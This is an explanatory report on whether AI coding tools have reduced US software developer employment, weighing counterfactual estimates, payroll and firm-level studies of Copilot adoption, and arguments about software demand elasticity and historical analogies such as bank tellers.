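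Crane and Soto also applied the method to the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI, where ChatGPT should have made little difference. They found no significant slowdown in most versions of this test. A smaller slowdown appeared when they left out 2022 and 2023, so some of the slowdown for coders in that version may have had causes that also affected other jobs.

### Where the 500,000 jobs come from

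To show how large a slowdown of 3 percentage points a year is, Crane and Soto took the 5.735 million coder jobs of November 2022 and reduced them by 3 percent a year for three years. The difference suggests that about 500,000 more coder jobs might have existed without AI. They do not conclude that AI has eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy, because most of the people who would have filled them probably found other work, and some may be using their coding skills in management or other occupations. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that AI creates by making the economy more productive.

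The counterfactual's growth rate after ChatGPT looks too high. Before ChatGPT, coder employment was already falling behind the counterfactual by about 1 percent a year. Afterward, it grew by 1.0 percent a year but fell behind by 4.2 percent a year, so the counterfactual must have grown by about 5.2 percent a year. In employer data from Crane and Soto's paper, total private employment grew by 0.8 percent a year after ChatGPT, and employment in computer systems design, the industry that employs the most coders, shrank by 1.25 percent a year.

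Noise in the household survey could explain part of this. Suppose the survey shows one industry rising from 100 to 110 jobs and another falling from 110 to 100, when neither has really changed. The growth rates are +10 percent and −9.1 percent, which average to +0.45 percent even though total jobs are the same. Over many months, these errors add up to growth that never happened. They would cancel out of the slowdown if they were equally large before and after 2022, but if the survey became noisier, the estimated slowdown of 3.2 points would be too large.

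When Crane and Soto included coders in the industry growth rates, the counterfactual grew by a more plausible 1.5 percent a year after ChatGPT, and the slowdown was 2.2 points instead of 3.2. The same calculation as before gives about 380,000 jobs. However, this version can understate the slowdown, because slower growth in coder employment also slows the growth of the industry, which lowers the counterfactual.

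### When did coders fall behind?

The gap between coder employment and the counterfactual widened significantly only in the middle of 2024, more than a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared. Crane and Soto think this delay is plausible because firms would have watched AI improve before changing their hiring. Coding agents were still rare in 2024, and experiments at the time found modest gains from AI. Given what the tools could do then, a firm would have had little reason to employ 3 percent fewer coders each year, but it might have hired less because it expected the tools to improve.

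Crane and Soto used a formal test, the Bai–Perron test, which finds the points where a series' trend changes without needing dates specified in advance. It found changes in October 2017, March 2020 and June 2022, but not in November 2022 or in 2024. The 2017 change has no obvious explanation and may be noise, and March 2020 is the start of the pandemic. June 2022 is five months before ChatGPT was released. GitHub Copilot already existed, but Crane and Soto doubt that it was the cause. They think the test probably merged the end of the pandemic's effects with a later change due to AI. That may be right, but several explanations that don't involve AI would fit a mid-2022 change at least as well.

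The result also depends on who counts as a coder. About half of the estimates lost statistical significance when Crane and Soto made the group a quarter larger or smaller. The slowdown was 1.2 points with a group half the size and 1.8 points with one twice the size, and neither was significant at the 5 percent level. In one version with the half-size group, which left out 2022 and 2023, coder employment grew faster relative to the counterfactual after ChatGPT. Crane and Soto take the weaker results as a sign that their original group was well chosen, since a group that is too wide or too narrow should blur the effect. Another possibility is that the original group gave an unusually clear result by chance.

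Other changes to the method had less effect. When Crane and Soto excluded computer systems design, the slowdown grew to 4.3 points. When they ended the data in 2024, to avoid a change in how the survey classifies industries, it was 2.3 points. Both estimates were statistically significant.

### Overhiring and interest rates

Technology companies hired unusually fast during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online. Employment at software publishers rose by 14.6 percent between 2021 and 2022, according to FRED's *Employment for Information* (2026), and by only 2.2 percent in total over the next three years. If companies had hired more people than they needed, they might have stopped hiring until demand caught up.

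In the employer data in Crane and Soto, software industry employment grew by 8.8 percent a year before the pandemic and by 10.4 percent a year from February 2020 to October 2022. By the end of that period, it was about 4 percent above its old path, or half a year of growth at the old rate. By this rough calculation, a six-month pause would have returned employment to that path, but it has been flat for about three years.

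Overhiring can explain such a long pause only if the earlier growth trend was already too fast. Crane and Soto's comparison of industries gives some support for this. Industries that grew quickly before the pandemic generally grew more slowly afterward, and in mid-2025 coder-intensive industries as a group exactly fit this pattern. Their average growth since 2020 was roughly half its earlier rate, as was growth in all private employment. By this measure, their slowdown was not unusual, although Crane and Soto note that this will change if slow growth continues.

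Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made it more expensive to fund products that will not earn money for years, as many software projects will not. Advertising revenue at Google and Meta also fell that year, and the collapse of the exchange FTX in November damaged confidence in cryptocurrency, another industry that employed developers. These pressures fit the timing of the fall in developer job postings better than AI does. Most of the fall came in 2022 and 2023, when AI could complete lines of code but could rarely carry out a whole task.

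These explanations cannot as easily account for the whole result, because the counterfactual already removes anything that affects all of an industry's staff equally. Coders fell behind their colleagues even in industries that employ few coders, where a slump in technology should matter less. But the correction works only if employers cut all occupations in the same proportion. If companies had hired too many developers specifically during the pandemic, or if high interest rates led them to cancel new software while keeping their accountants and salespeople, coders would have fallen behind even without AI. Neither possibility easily explains why the gap widened in mid-2024, two years after rates began to rise, unless firms were slow to cut projects already under way.

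The AI boom has added some coding jobs, but probably not enough to hide a large loss elsewhere. Crane and Soto estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ fewer than 15,000 people, not all of them coders. Multiplying that figure by six, to allow for start-ups and the AI groups at other large companies, still gives less than 2 percent of US coders.

### The tax rule on research costs

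A change in US tax law may have made developers more expensive just as the slowdown began. Until 2022, companies could deduct the full cost of research and development in the year they spent the money. Starting that year, the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. Software development generally counts as research under the tax code, so the rule covered developers' salaries.

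For example, a start-up might sell $1 million of software in a year and spend all of it on developers. Before 2022, it would have had no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct at most a fifth of the salaries in the first year, leaving at least $800,000 of taxable income. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, it would owe at least $168,000, with none of that year's revenue left to pay it. It could deduct the rest of the salaries in later years, so the rule mostly hurt firms that were short of cash or growing quickly.

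Unlike overhiring or a fall in demand, this rule raised the cost of developers relative to accountants and salespeople, so Crane and Soto's comparison of coders with their colleagues does not remove its effect. There is little research on how much it mattered. One of the two studies they cite found that the rule reduced spending on research and development, while the other, which covered more firms over a longer period, found no reduction in companies' internal research. Crane and Soto find some reassurance in the slowdown in industries with few coders, where they think the rule would matter less, but a bank or retailer that builds its own software also has to spread the cost.

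Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, which made US developers cheaper to employ in the same months that coding agents spread. Either change could have led firms to advertise more software jobs, so the recent rise in postings is harder to interpret. The deduction cannot be the whole explanation, because Indeed Hiring Lab measured the rise from February, five months before the law passed. Software's share of postings also rose in several countries where US tax law gives most employers no reason to hire.

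## Which developers are being hired less, and is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while the number of older developers grew. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused. The best evidence that AI caused some of it comes from a later study of firms that bought GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

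### The payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records from ADP, whose clients employ over 26 million people in the US. The records give job titles for most workers and cover far more young developers than the household survey does. The sample in the August 2026 revision, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

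The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using scores from earlier research in which GPT-4 rated how much language models could help with each task in an occupation. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (89/110 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

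Older workers had no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its workers.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Workers of all ages have left their jobs less often since 2022, and among young workers, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. If firms had been replacing young staff with AI, more young workers should have left.

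Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared how people use AI across occupations, using Anthropic data that separate conversations in which people hand a task to Claude from those in which they work on it with Claude's help. Occupations one standard deviation above average for handing over tasks had about 10 percentage points less employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. Working with Claude's help had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners' work, but the finding depends on Claude having classified the conversations correctly.

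### Could something else explain the gap?

Fortune (2026) reported that critics of the payroll study offered other explanations. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others blamed overhiring, remote work and distortions from the pandemic.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered the interest rate argument in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Occupations whose employment is most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. In the August revision, adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap between the most and least exposed young workers at 18 percentage points. But the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss how the 2022 rise in rates affected office work, and software in particular.

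The timing is harder to explain by AI. SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to weaken after interest rates rose in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out in November. In the payroll data, the most exposed young workers gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the fall had only undone the pandemic boom, it would have stopped in late 2022, when the 13-point gain was gone. About 17 of the 30 points came later. A return to normal is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, but changes other than AI since 2022 could still have contributed.

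To remove the effect of shocks that hit whole companies, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared groups of workers within each firm. In simplified form, their model is

ln E[n(f, q, t)] = a(f, q) + b(f, t) + c(q, t)

Here n(f, q, t) is the number of workers of a given age at firm f, in exposure group q, in month t, and E is the expected value. The term a is the firm's usual staffing in that group, and b captures anything that affects the whole firm that month, such as a hiring freeze. The term c is the remaining change in each exposure group relative to the least exposed group. If a firm cuts its least exposed young staff by 10 percent and its most exposed by 20 percent, b captures the 10 percent cut and c corresponds to a relative decline of about 11 percent, since 0.8/0.9 is 0.89.

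The first version of the payroll study reported a within-firm decline in employment of 13 percent for the most exposed young workers, and a November 2025 update put it at 16 percent. In the February note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that this decline became significant only in 2024, so other causes were probably at least partly responsible for earlier losses. Crane and Soto also found that coders began to fall clearly behind their colleagues in 2024.

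The estimate has since weakened. For the 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched job titles to occupations more accurately and filled in missing occupation codes. Under the original analysis rules, the new data show a decline of only about 5 percent for the most exposed group, which could easily be chance. The next most exposed group still has a significant decline of about 12 percent. Software development is in the most exposed group, so the firm-level evidence is now less clear for developers than it was in 2025. Like Crane and Soto's comparison of coders with their colleagues, the method can't separate the effect of AI from that of a shock to one kind of work, such as a wave of canceled software projects.

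Adjusting for education changes the estimated gap more than adjusting for interest rates does. Exposed occupations employ more college graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this, the 18-point gap fell to 9 points and was only marginally significant. They point out that the adjustment may remove some of AI's own effect, because language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. If so, the true gap is nearer 18 points, but it is nearer 9 if graduates of the pandemic years were less well prepared or if demand for graduates was falling for reasons other than AI.

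Remote work might also have made firms reluctant to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used data from online career profiles and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on payroll data, the link with AI exposure remained and the link with remote work largely disappeared. Neither result is decisive, because many jobs that people can do remotely are also exposed to AI.

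Critics have also questioned the exposure scores, but the payroll result holds with five alternative measures, under which employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 10 to 13 percent. All of these scores are fixed, though, and jobs change. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored 9.4 million US job postings from 2021 to mid-2025 by the tasks each one described. Average exposure began falling in late 2023. About half of the fall came from firms advertising fewer exposed jobs, and about 40 percent from firms listing different tasks for the same kinds of job. A fixed score for software developers therefore does not reflect changes that some employers have already made to the work.

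Finally, the firms in the ADP payroll sample are not typical. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of the most exposed young workers fell 13 points behind that of the least exposed in the ADP data, but only 2 points behind in the Census Bureau's much larger American Community Survey. The difference comes mostly from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey, so the payroll figures look more trustworthy for developers than for young workers in general. They may still understate employment growth among developers of all ages. ADP Research found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, but Crane and Soto's household survey data show fast growth in coder employment for most of that period.

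### Unemployment, adopting firms and Denmark

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) found no clear rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, although a rise might be expected if firms are hiring fewer young people. They did find that workers aged 22 to 25 started jobs in these occupations at a rate about 14 percent lower than before, a result on the edge of statistical significance. SIEPR's unemployment figures are similar, with a rise since 2022 of 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed.

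Slower hiring does not necessarily raise an occupation's unemployment rate. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job may take a job in sales, stay at university or keep working at a café, and in each case is not counted as an unemployed developer. Surveys usually assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not count toward any occupation's rate. SIEPR puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

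Results from studies of firms that adopt AI conflict more sharply. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) used résumés and job postings to compare US firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not. Junior employment at the adopters fell behind, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, while their senior employment kept growing. But SIEPR also cites a study of customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, in which employment at firms that bought AI tools grew by 10 percent over the next two years. The growth came from the firms that spent the most on AI per employee.

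*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked Danish workers' use of AI to records of their jobs and pay. Workers who used AI changed how they spent their time, but the effects on their employment, hours and earnings were close to zero. This contradicts the American results less than it seems to, because comparing workers who use AI with workers who don't can show whether employees lose hours or pay but can easily miss the people whom a firm decided not to hire.

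### Why comparisons between firms conflict

In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) offer an explanation for much of the disagreement. They studied 5,414 large firms in the Americas and Europe that used GitHub to manage their code before GitHub began selling the enterprise version of Copilot in January 2023. By mid-2025, 62 percent of these firms had bought it. They took each firm's hiring, departures and headcount by role and seniority from Revelio Labs, which compiles public career profiles.

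Comparing occupations can make a general slump look like an effect of AI. Technical hiring at the sampled firms began to fall in March 2022, ten months before they could buy Copilot. Even at firms that never adopted it, the average hiring rate fell from 2.7 percent of staff a month in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024.

Studies that compare AI adopters with other firms have a different problem, because the two groups already differed before adoption. Firms that later bought Copilot were larger and more technical than firms that did not, and their total headcount grew by 10.5 percent in the year to September 2022, compared with 5.4 percent at the other firms. They had hired unusually fast in 2021 and then slowed down. This slowdown looks like harm from AI in a study that measures hiring, but AI appears to have created jobs in a study that measures headcount, because the total still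 includes people hired during the boom.

Raymond and Dillon got both answers from the same firms.

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters before and after they bought Copilot | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Adopters and non-adopters, before and after November 2022 | −10.1% | +6.7% |
| Firms that had reached a contract review and firms that had not, after a year | −7.6% | −1.6%, not significant |

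The last row comes from their own method, which avoids comparing firms that chose to adopt with firms that chose not to.

### The contract-review experiment

At a large company, lawyers, security staff and the purchasing department all have to approve a new tool before developers can install it. GitHub's customers had contract reviews, usually once a year, that brought these people together. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had an easy chance to consider Copilot months before a firm with a review in November. GitHub had scheduled the reviews before Copilot went on sale, so their dates should be unrelated to how many developers a firm would otherwise have hired.

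This makes the review dates a natural experiment, because they divide firms in a way that resembles random assignment. Raymond and Dillon compared firms that had reached their first review since the launch with firms still waiting for theirs in the same calendar month. A year after the review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot, and their technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower. Technical hiring here includes software, data, test, infrastructure and security engineers.

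The 7.6 percent is an average over all the firms that had a review, most of which did not change their decision because of it. To estimate the effect on firms that adopted because of the review, Raymond and Dillon divided the change in hiring by the change in adoption:

effect of adopting = effect of the review on hiring / effect of the review on adoption

The change in hiring is −0.079 in logarithms. Dividing by 0.193 gives −0.41, a fall of about 34 percent in monthly hiring. The main estimate, which uses quarterly data, is a slightly smaller fall of 29 percent.

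The division also increases the uncertainty. The 95 percent interval for the 29 percent estimate runs from a fall of about 61 percent to a rise of about 9 percent, so it includes zero. The undivided estimate of 7.6 percent is narrowly statistically significant.

The method also requires that reviews affect hiring only through Copilot. If companies set their budgets at the same time as they review contracts, hiring might fall after a review for reasons unrelated to AI. Raymond and Dillon checked reviews from before Copilot's launch and found no effect on hiring in the following two quarters. Firms did not cut hiring of accountants after the post-launch reviews, so a general hiring freeze is a less likely explanation. Firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's salespeople had signed up their biggest customers early in the year, but adjusting for different trends by firm size and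 industry barely changed the results. Firms also posted about 14 percent fewer technical jobs a year after a review, and postings stayed open for as long as before, so firms probably wanted fewer people and were not just struggling to find them.

### Junior coding jobs

Copilot could complete code and answer questions about it, so it might have reduced hiring most in the roles that involve the most coding. To test this, Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read job descriptions from 2018 to 2022 and estimate the share of each that consisted of writing, testing, documenting or debugging code. The share was 47 percent for software engineers, 36 percent for application developers, 33 percent for data engineers and 22 percent for quality assurance engineers. It was lower for infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineers.

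Hiring fell in junior jobs that consisted mostly of coding. Neither factor alone was linked to a significantly larger fall: hiring did not fall significantly more in roles with more coding, or more for junior than for experienced workers across all technical roles. Among firms led to adopt Copilot, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced software engineers and of systems and infrastructure engineers did not change detectably. The evidence for this pattern is statistically stronger than the evidence for the overall fall of 29 percent.

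Some juniors got other technical jobs at the same firms. Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption reduced this share to 52 percent. They count interns, trainees and early-career employees as junior, so the group does not exactly match the payroll study's workers aged 22 to 25.

Junior hiring has fallen even though beginners gained the most speed from Copilot in company experiments. Firms can benefit from that saved time without hiring more beginners. Junior developers often get small, clearly described tasks, which an experienced colleague with an AI tool can do without writing instructions for someone else or reviewing the result twice. An experienced developer's coding is harder to hand over because the job also involves design and responsibility for the system.

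In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) report the same shift from interviews in South Korea with six experienced software engineers and eight students or recent graduates. They concluded that work that used to go to beginners now stays with senior engineers and their AI tools. They recruited participants through their own contacts, so the interviews can show how the change happens but not how common it is. They also worry that beginners are losing the practice they need to become senior engineers. If so, firms that save money by hiring fewer juniors now may struggle to find experienced developers later.

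Firms have already become more selective about experienced hires. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, newly hired experienced software engineers had an average of 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree, and the share with a graduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher. Firms hired about 13 percent fewer of these engineers from outside, while the number of positions they filled internally did not change significantly. This preference for experience fits Indeed's finding that senior roles made up most of the recent rise in software postings. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that firms moved technical hiring to India, though those estimates are very imprecise.

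### Why headcount hardly moved

The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's data made about 55 technical hires a quarter before Copilot. A fall of 29 percent reduces this to 39, or 16 fewer hires. For a firm with about 8,000 employees, that is 0.2 percent of the workforce per quarter. (By coincidence, average technical hiring at all the sampled firms also fell from 55 to 39 a quarter between 2022 and 2024, for all reasons combined.)

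The average firm hired 16 fewer technical workers per quarter, which is 0.2 percent of its 8,000 employees but about 2 percent of its 823 technical workers. If that shortfall lasted a full year and as many people left as before, the firm would have 64 fewer technical workers than otherwise, or about 8 percent. The real shortfall after one year was probably smaller, because hiring declined gradually after the review.

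Raymond and Dillon found no significant change in technical headcount, but their method could not have detected even an 8 percent loss. A review led only about one extra firm in five to adopt, so an 8 percent loss at those firms would appear as a difference of about 1.5 percent between firms that had and had not reached a review. They estimated a difference of 1.6 percent, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, which is consistent with either no effect on headcount or a considerable one. They also found no significant change in separations, and could rule out an increase of more than about 12 percent at firms that had reached a review.

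A large fall in hiring can be hard to see for another reason. Before Copilot, the sampled firms hired about 2.55 percent of their total staff each month and lost about 1.92 percent. The table applies these rates to 1,000 employees, then reduces hiring by 29 percent.

| | Old hiring rate | Hiring 29% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Hires in the first month | 25.5 | 18.1 |
| Departures in the first month | 19.2 | 19.2 |
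| Change in the first month | +6.3 | −1.1 |
| Employees after 12 months | about 1,078 | about 987 |

After a year, the group is only about 1 percent smaller than when it started, a fall that a household survey could not distinguish from noise. But it has about 8 percent fewer people than it would have had at the old hiring rate. If fewer employees also leave because other firms are hiring less, as happened across the US after 2022, headcount will take even longer to fall. People looking for a first job are affected immediately, because more than a quarter of the openings have gone.

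### How much of the hiring slump did Copilot cause?

Raymond and Dillon used their estimates to calculate how much Copilot contributed to the fall in technical hiring between 2022 and 2024, which was about 16 hires per firm each quarter. Copilot explains 10 percent of the fall if every firm responded by the average amount measured after a review. It explains 19 percent if only the firms that adopted it because of their review cut hiring by the larger estimate, and 51 percent if all adopters cut hiring that much.

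The highest figure, 51 percent, requires the most assumptions and is not a strict upper limit. Firms that bought Copilot without waiting for a review may have been keener to expand with it and may have cut hiring less, but they could also have cut it more. Still, the calculation suggests that half or more of the slump had other causes, such as higher interest rates, earlier overhiring or the tax rule on research costs. AI is a likely cause of the fall in junior coding jobs at these firms, but it probably did not start the slump, because Copilot was not yet on sale to them when hiring began to fall.

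The study shows how individual firms responded, but the effect on the whole economy could be smaller or larger. A graduate whom a bank does not hire may find a programming job at a smaller company. But if adopters use Copilot to win customers from competitors, those competitors may need fewer developers too. The payroll study covers more of the economy, but it may miss young developers who moved to new firms outside the ADP sample.

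Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Microsoft provided data that outsiders could not otherwise have obtained, and evidence that Copilot reduces junior hiring may not be good publicity for the company. Raymond and Dillon also can't tell whether firms hired fewer juniors because Copilot had already saved them work or because managers expected it to.

Their data end in June 2025, before Anthropic and Cursor began selling their coding agents to large firms on enterprise terms in August and October. Firms may have responded differently to those agents, which can do some tasks that would have gone to an experienced engineer in 2023.

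## Could cheaper software increase the demand for developers?

Firms that bought Copilot hired fewer junior developers, but AI could still increase the total number of developers if it makes software so much cheaper that customers order far more of it. This would be a case of the Jevons paradox, the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that using a resource such as coal more efficiently could increase its total consumption. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Jevons paradox*, suggested that the same might happen with code. If each engineer can deliver more, firms that could never justify custom software might start hiring engineers to write it.

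### When does faster work create jobs?

The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, worked out the condition with a simple model. A is the amount of software one developer produces in a year, w is a developer's yearly pay, and L is the number of developers. If software companies compete and developers' pay is their only cost, the price of a unit of software is

p = w / A

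Customers buy an amount D(p) at that price, and developers have to produce it, so D(p) = A × L. The number of developers is therefore

L = D(p) / A

A rise in A increases D(p) by lowering the price, but it also reduces the number of developers needed for each unit. The demand elasticity, e, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If e is the same at every price, purchases grow in proportion to A^e. Dividing by A gives

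L = L₀ × A^(e − 1)

where L₀ is the original number of developers and A now starts at 1. Employment rises if e is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

Suppose output per developer (A) rises to 1.25 times its earlier level, as it would for a developer who spends 30 percent of the time coding and does that part three times as fast. The price of software falls by 20 percent. If the price elasticity of demand (e) is 0.5, customers buy 12 percent more software and employment falls by 11 percent. If e is 1, they buy 25 percent more and employment stays the same. If e is 1.5, they buy 40 percent more and employment rises by 12 percent.

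In practice, the price would probably fall by less than 20 percent. Software companies also pay for servers, sales staff and customer support. If developers' pay is half of the cost and nothing else gets cheaper, the price falls by only 10 percent. The price also falls by 10 percent if developers' pay is the whole cost but companies keep half of the savings as profit. The table shows the change in developer employment for the same 25 percent gain in productivity.

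| Demand elasticity | Price falls 20% | Price falls 10% | Price does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11% | −16% | −20% |
| 1 | 0% | −11% | −20% |
| 1.5 | +12% | −6% | −20% |
| 2.5 | +40% | +4% | −20% |

With a 10 percent price cut, employment grows only if the elasticity is above about 2.1. If developers' pay is half of the cost and companies also keep half of the savings, the elasticity has to be above 4. The last column is too pessimistic as a forecast, because companies may spend their extra profit on new products. Companies that write software for their own use get the full saving, which makes more internal projects worthwhile.

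### How strongly do buyers respond to price?

Estimates of how demand for a single program responds to price are a poor guide to the software market as a whole. *Evaluating Pricing Strategy Using e-Commerce Data* used Amazon sales to estimate these responses for individual programs. Demand for Microsoft Office Professional responded even more to the price of the cheaper Standard version than to its own price. A customer who switches between versions has not bought more software, so demand for one product can be very elastic while demand for software in general is not. Developer employment depends on how the whole market responds. Whether total demand would grow more than proportionally as prices fall is an open empirical question, according to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026).

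Official statistics do not settle the question either. *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025), a data series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, shows that the price of custom software fell by only 0.6 percent between 2022 and 2024. The agency's *Real Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025) shows that real investment in custom software rose by 10 percent over the same period, from $267 billion to $294 billion in 2017 dollars. Together, these changes imply a price elasticity of about 17, which is too high to be plausible. Either demand grew for reasons unrelated to price, or the index missed most of the fall in price. Investment had grown by 33 percent in the previous two years, so these figures show no surge in demand after ChatGPT. The data also end before coding agents became common.

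There is good reason to distrust the price index. The official method relies largely on license prices and on the wages of programmers and systems analysts, with an adjustment for productivity (Fleming 2024, *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*). If AI makes developers faster and the adjustment does not keep up, the index will barely fall. Fleming estimated that business software prices fell by 6.4 percent a year from 2015 to 2021, while the official figure was 2.0 percent.

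### Bessen's evidence that demand is keeping up

Bessen argued in March 2026 that AI has not eliminated developers' jobs because demand for software is growing faster than productivity. He calculated that US software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew by about 9.3 percent a year, so firms needed more developers even though each one produced more.

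Bessen calls his evidence preliminary and the recent figures "only suggestive", because they cover just three years. Output per developer grew 6.0 percent a year instead of 3.9 percent, which put it about 6 percent above the old trend after three years. So far, this gain is far smaller than the 30 to 50 percent or more in the case studies he cites.

Bessen's comparison depends on the price index, since real output is spending divided by prices. He notes that Fleming and others have found similar price declines. Software that firms write for themselves poses another problem because it is never sold. In the national accounts, statisticians estimate its value from production costs, mainly developers' pay, and assume that developers spend half their time on new or improved software. For this software, growth in output per developer partly reflects the statisticians' assumption about productivity.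 To the extent that Bessen's series includes such software, the series cannot independently confirm that developers have become faster.

Even if Bessen's figures are right, they do not show that lower prices caused the growth in demand. Since 2003, smartphones, cloud computing and nearly universal internet access have given people new reasons to buy software, and would have done so even if prices had not fallen. Bessen points out that employment grew from 2003 to 2025 while output per developer rose by 150 percent, and he finds it hard to see why a further 50 percent rise would reduce employment. But the earlier rise took 22 years. If AI produced a 50 percent gain in three years, demand would have much less time to grow for other reasons.

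The recent slowdown in employment growth also fits poorly with Bessen's argument. In his 2019 model, when demand is elastic, faster productivity growth makes employment grow faster. Since 2022, productivity growth has risen on his measure, but growth in coder employment has slowed from 4.9 percent to about 1.0 percent a year. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring could have hidden an increase in demand, so the slowdown does not refute his argument. But because growth has slowed, the continued increase in developer jobs is weak evidence that AI is creating them.

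Raymond and Dillon provide evidence from individual firms. They write the number of workers a firm needs in a particular group, such as junior software engineers, as

L = m × T / a

where T is the firm's total amount of software work, m is the share of it that goes to the group, and a is the amount of work each member completes. If cheaper coding leads a firm to take on 10 percent more work, but juniors' share of it falls by 15 percent and each junior does 20 percent more, the firm needs 22 percent fewer juniors (1.10 × 0.85 / 1.20 ≈ 0.78).

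Raymond and Dillon could not observe T, m or a separately. But adopters hired fewer technical workers in the year after their contract reviews, so any extra software work was too small to keep hiring at its old level. This may be weak evidence about the longer run, because the firms in their sample were 47 years old on average and some of the new demand could go to younger firms that build new products.

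### Bank tellers and cash machines

The cash machine is the usual historical example of a technology that took over part of a job without reducing the number of jobs. US banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and rapidly added more from the mid-1990s. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) summarizes Bessen's data, which show that teller employment held steady and even rose slightly as the machines spread.

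Cash machines reduced the number of tellers a bank needed in each branch, which had averaged 20 in urban branches, according to the trade website ATM Marketplace. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. If a branch needs 15 tellers instead of 20, for example, a bank with a third more branches employs as many tellers as before.

Tellers still became a much smaller share of bank staff. Crane and Soto estimate that if tellers had kept their share, their numbers would have grown sharply after 1980. Coders may be in a similar position, since their numbers have grown, but more slowly than those of their colleagues.

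The history of bank tellers is only weak evidence that automation creates jobs. The Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine* puts teller employment at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. But employment was roughly flat from about 1980, so most of that increase must have come before cash machines were common. Changes in banking regulation also encouraged banks to open branches, so the machines cannot account for all of the growth. Teller employment has since fallen steeply. Fortune (2026) concludes that cash machines did not increase teller employment in the long run, and adds that accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew.

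Employment in other occupations has grown after machines took over part of the work. Crane and Soto found that the number of people who program computer-controlled machine tools rose dramatically after 1980, although the industries that employed them were flat or shrinking. Bessen noted in 2019 that paralegal jobs had increased as the use of software for searching legal documents grew. But these cases are not enough to predict the outcome for developers, because coding agents take on more of a developer's tasks with each new model, whereas a cash machine does a fixed set of tasks.

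### Could the demand for software run out?

Demand does not stay elastic forever. Bessen estimated the elasticity of demand for three products at the start and end of long periods of falling prices, though he calls the estimates very rough.

| Product | Early elasticity | Later elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

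During the nineteenth century, US textile workers became nearly thirty times as productive, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed more workers. By the mid-twentieth century, people had enough cloth that lower prices no longer made them buy much more. Employment in the main branch of the industry fell from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

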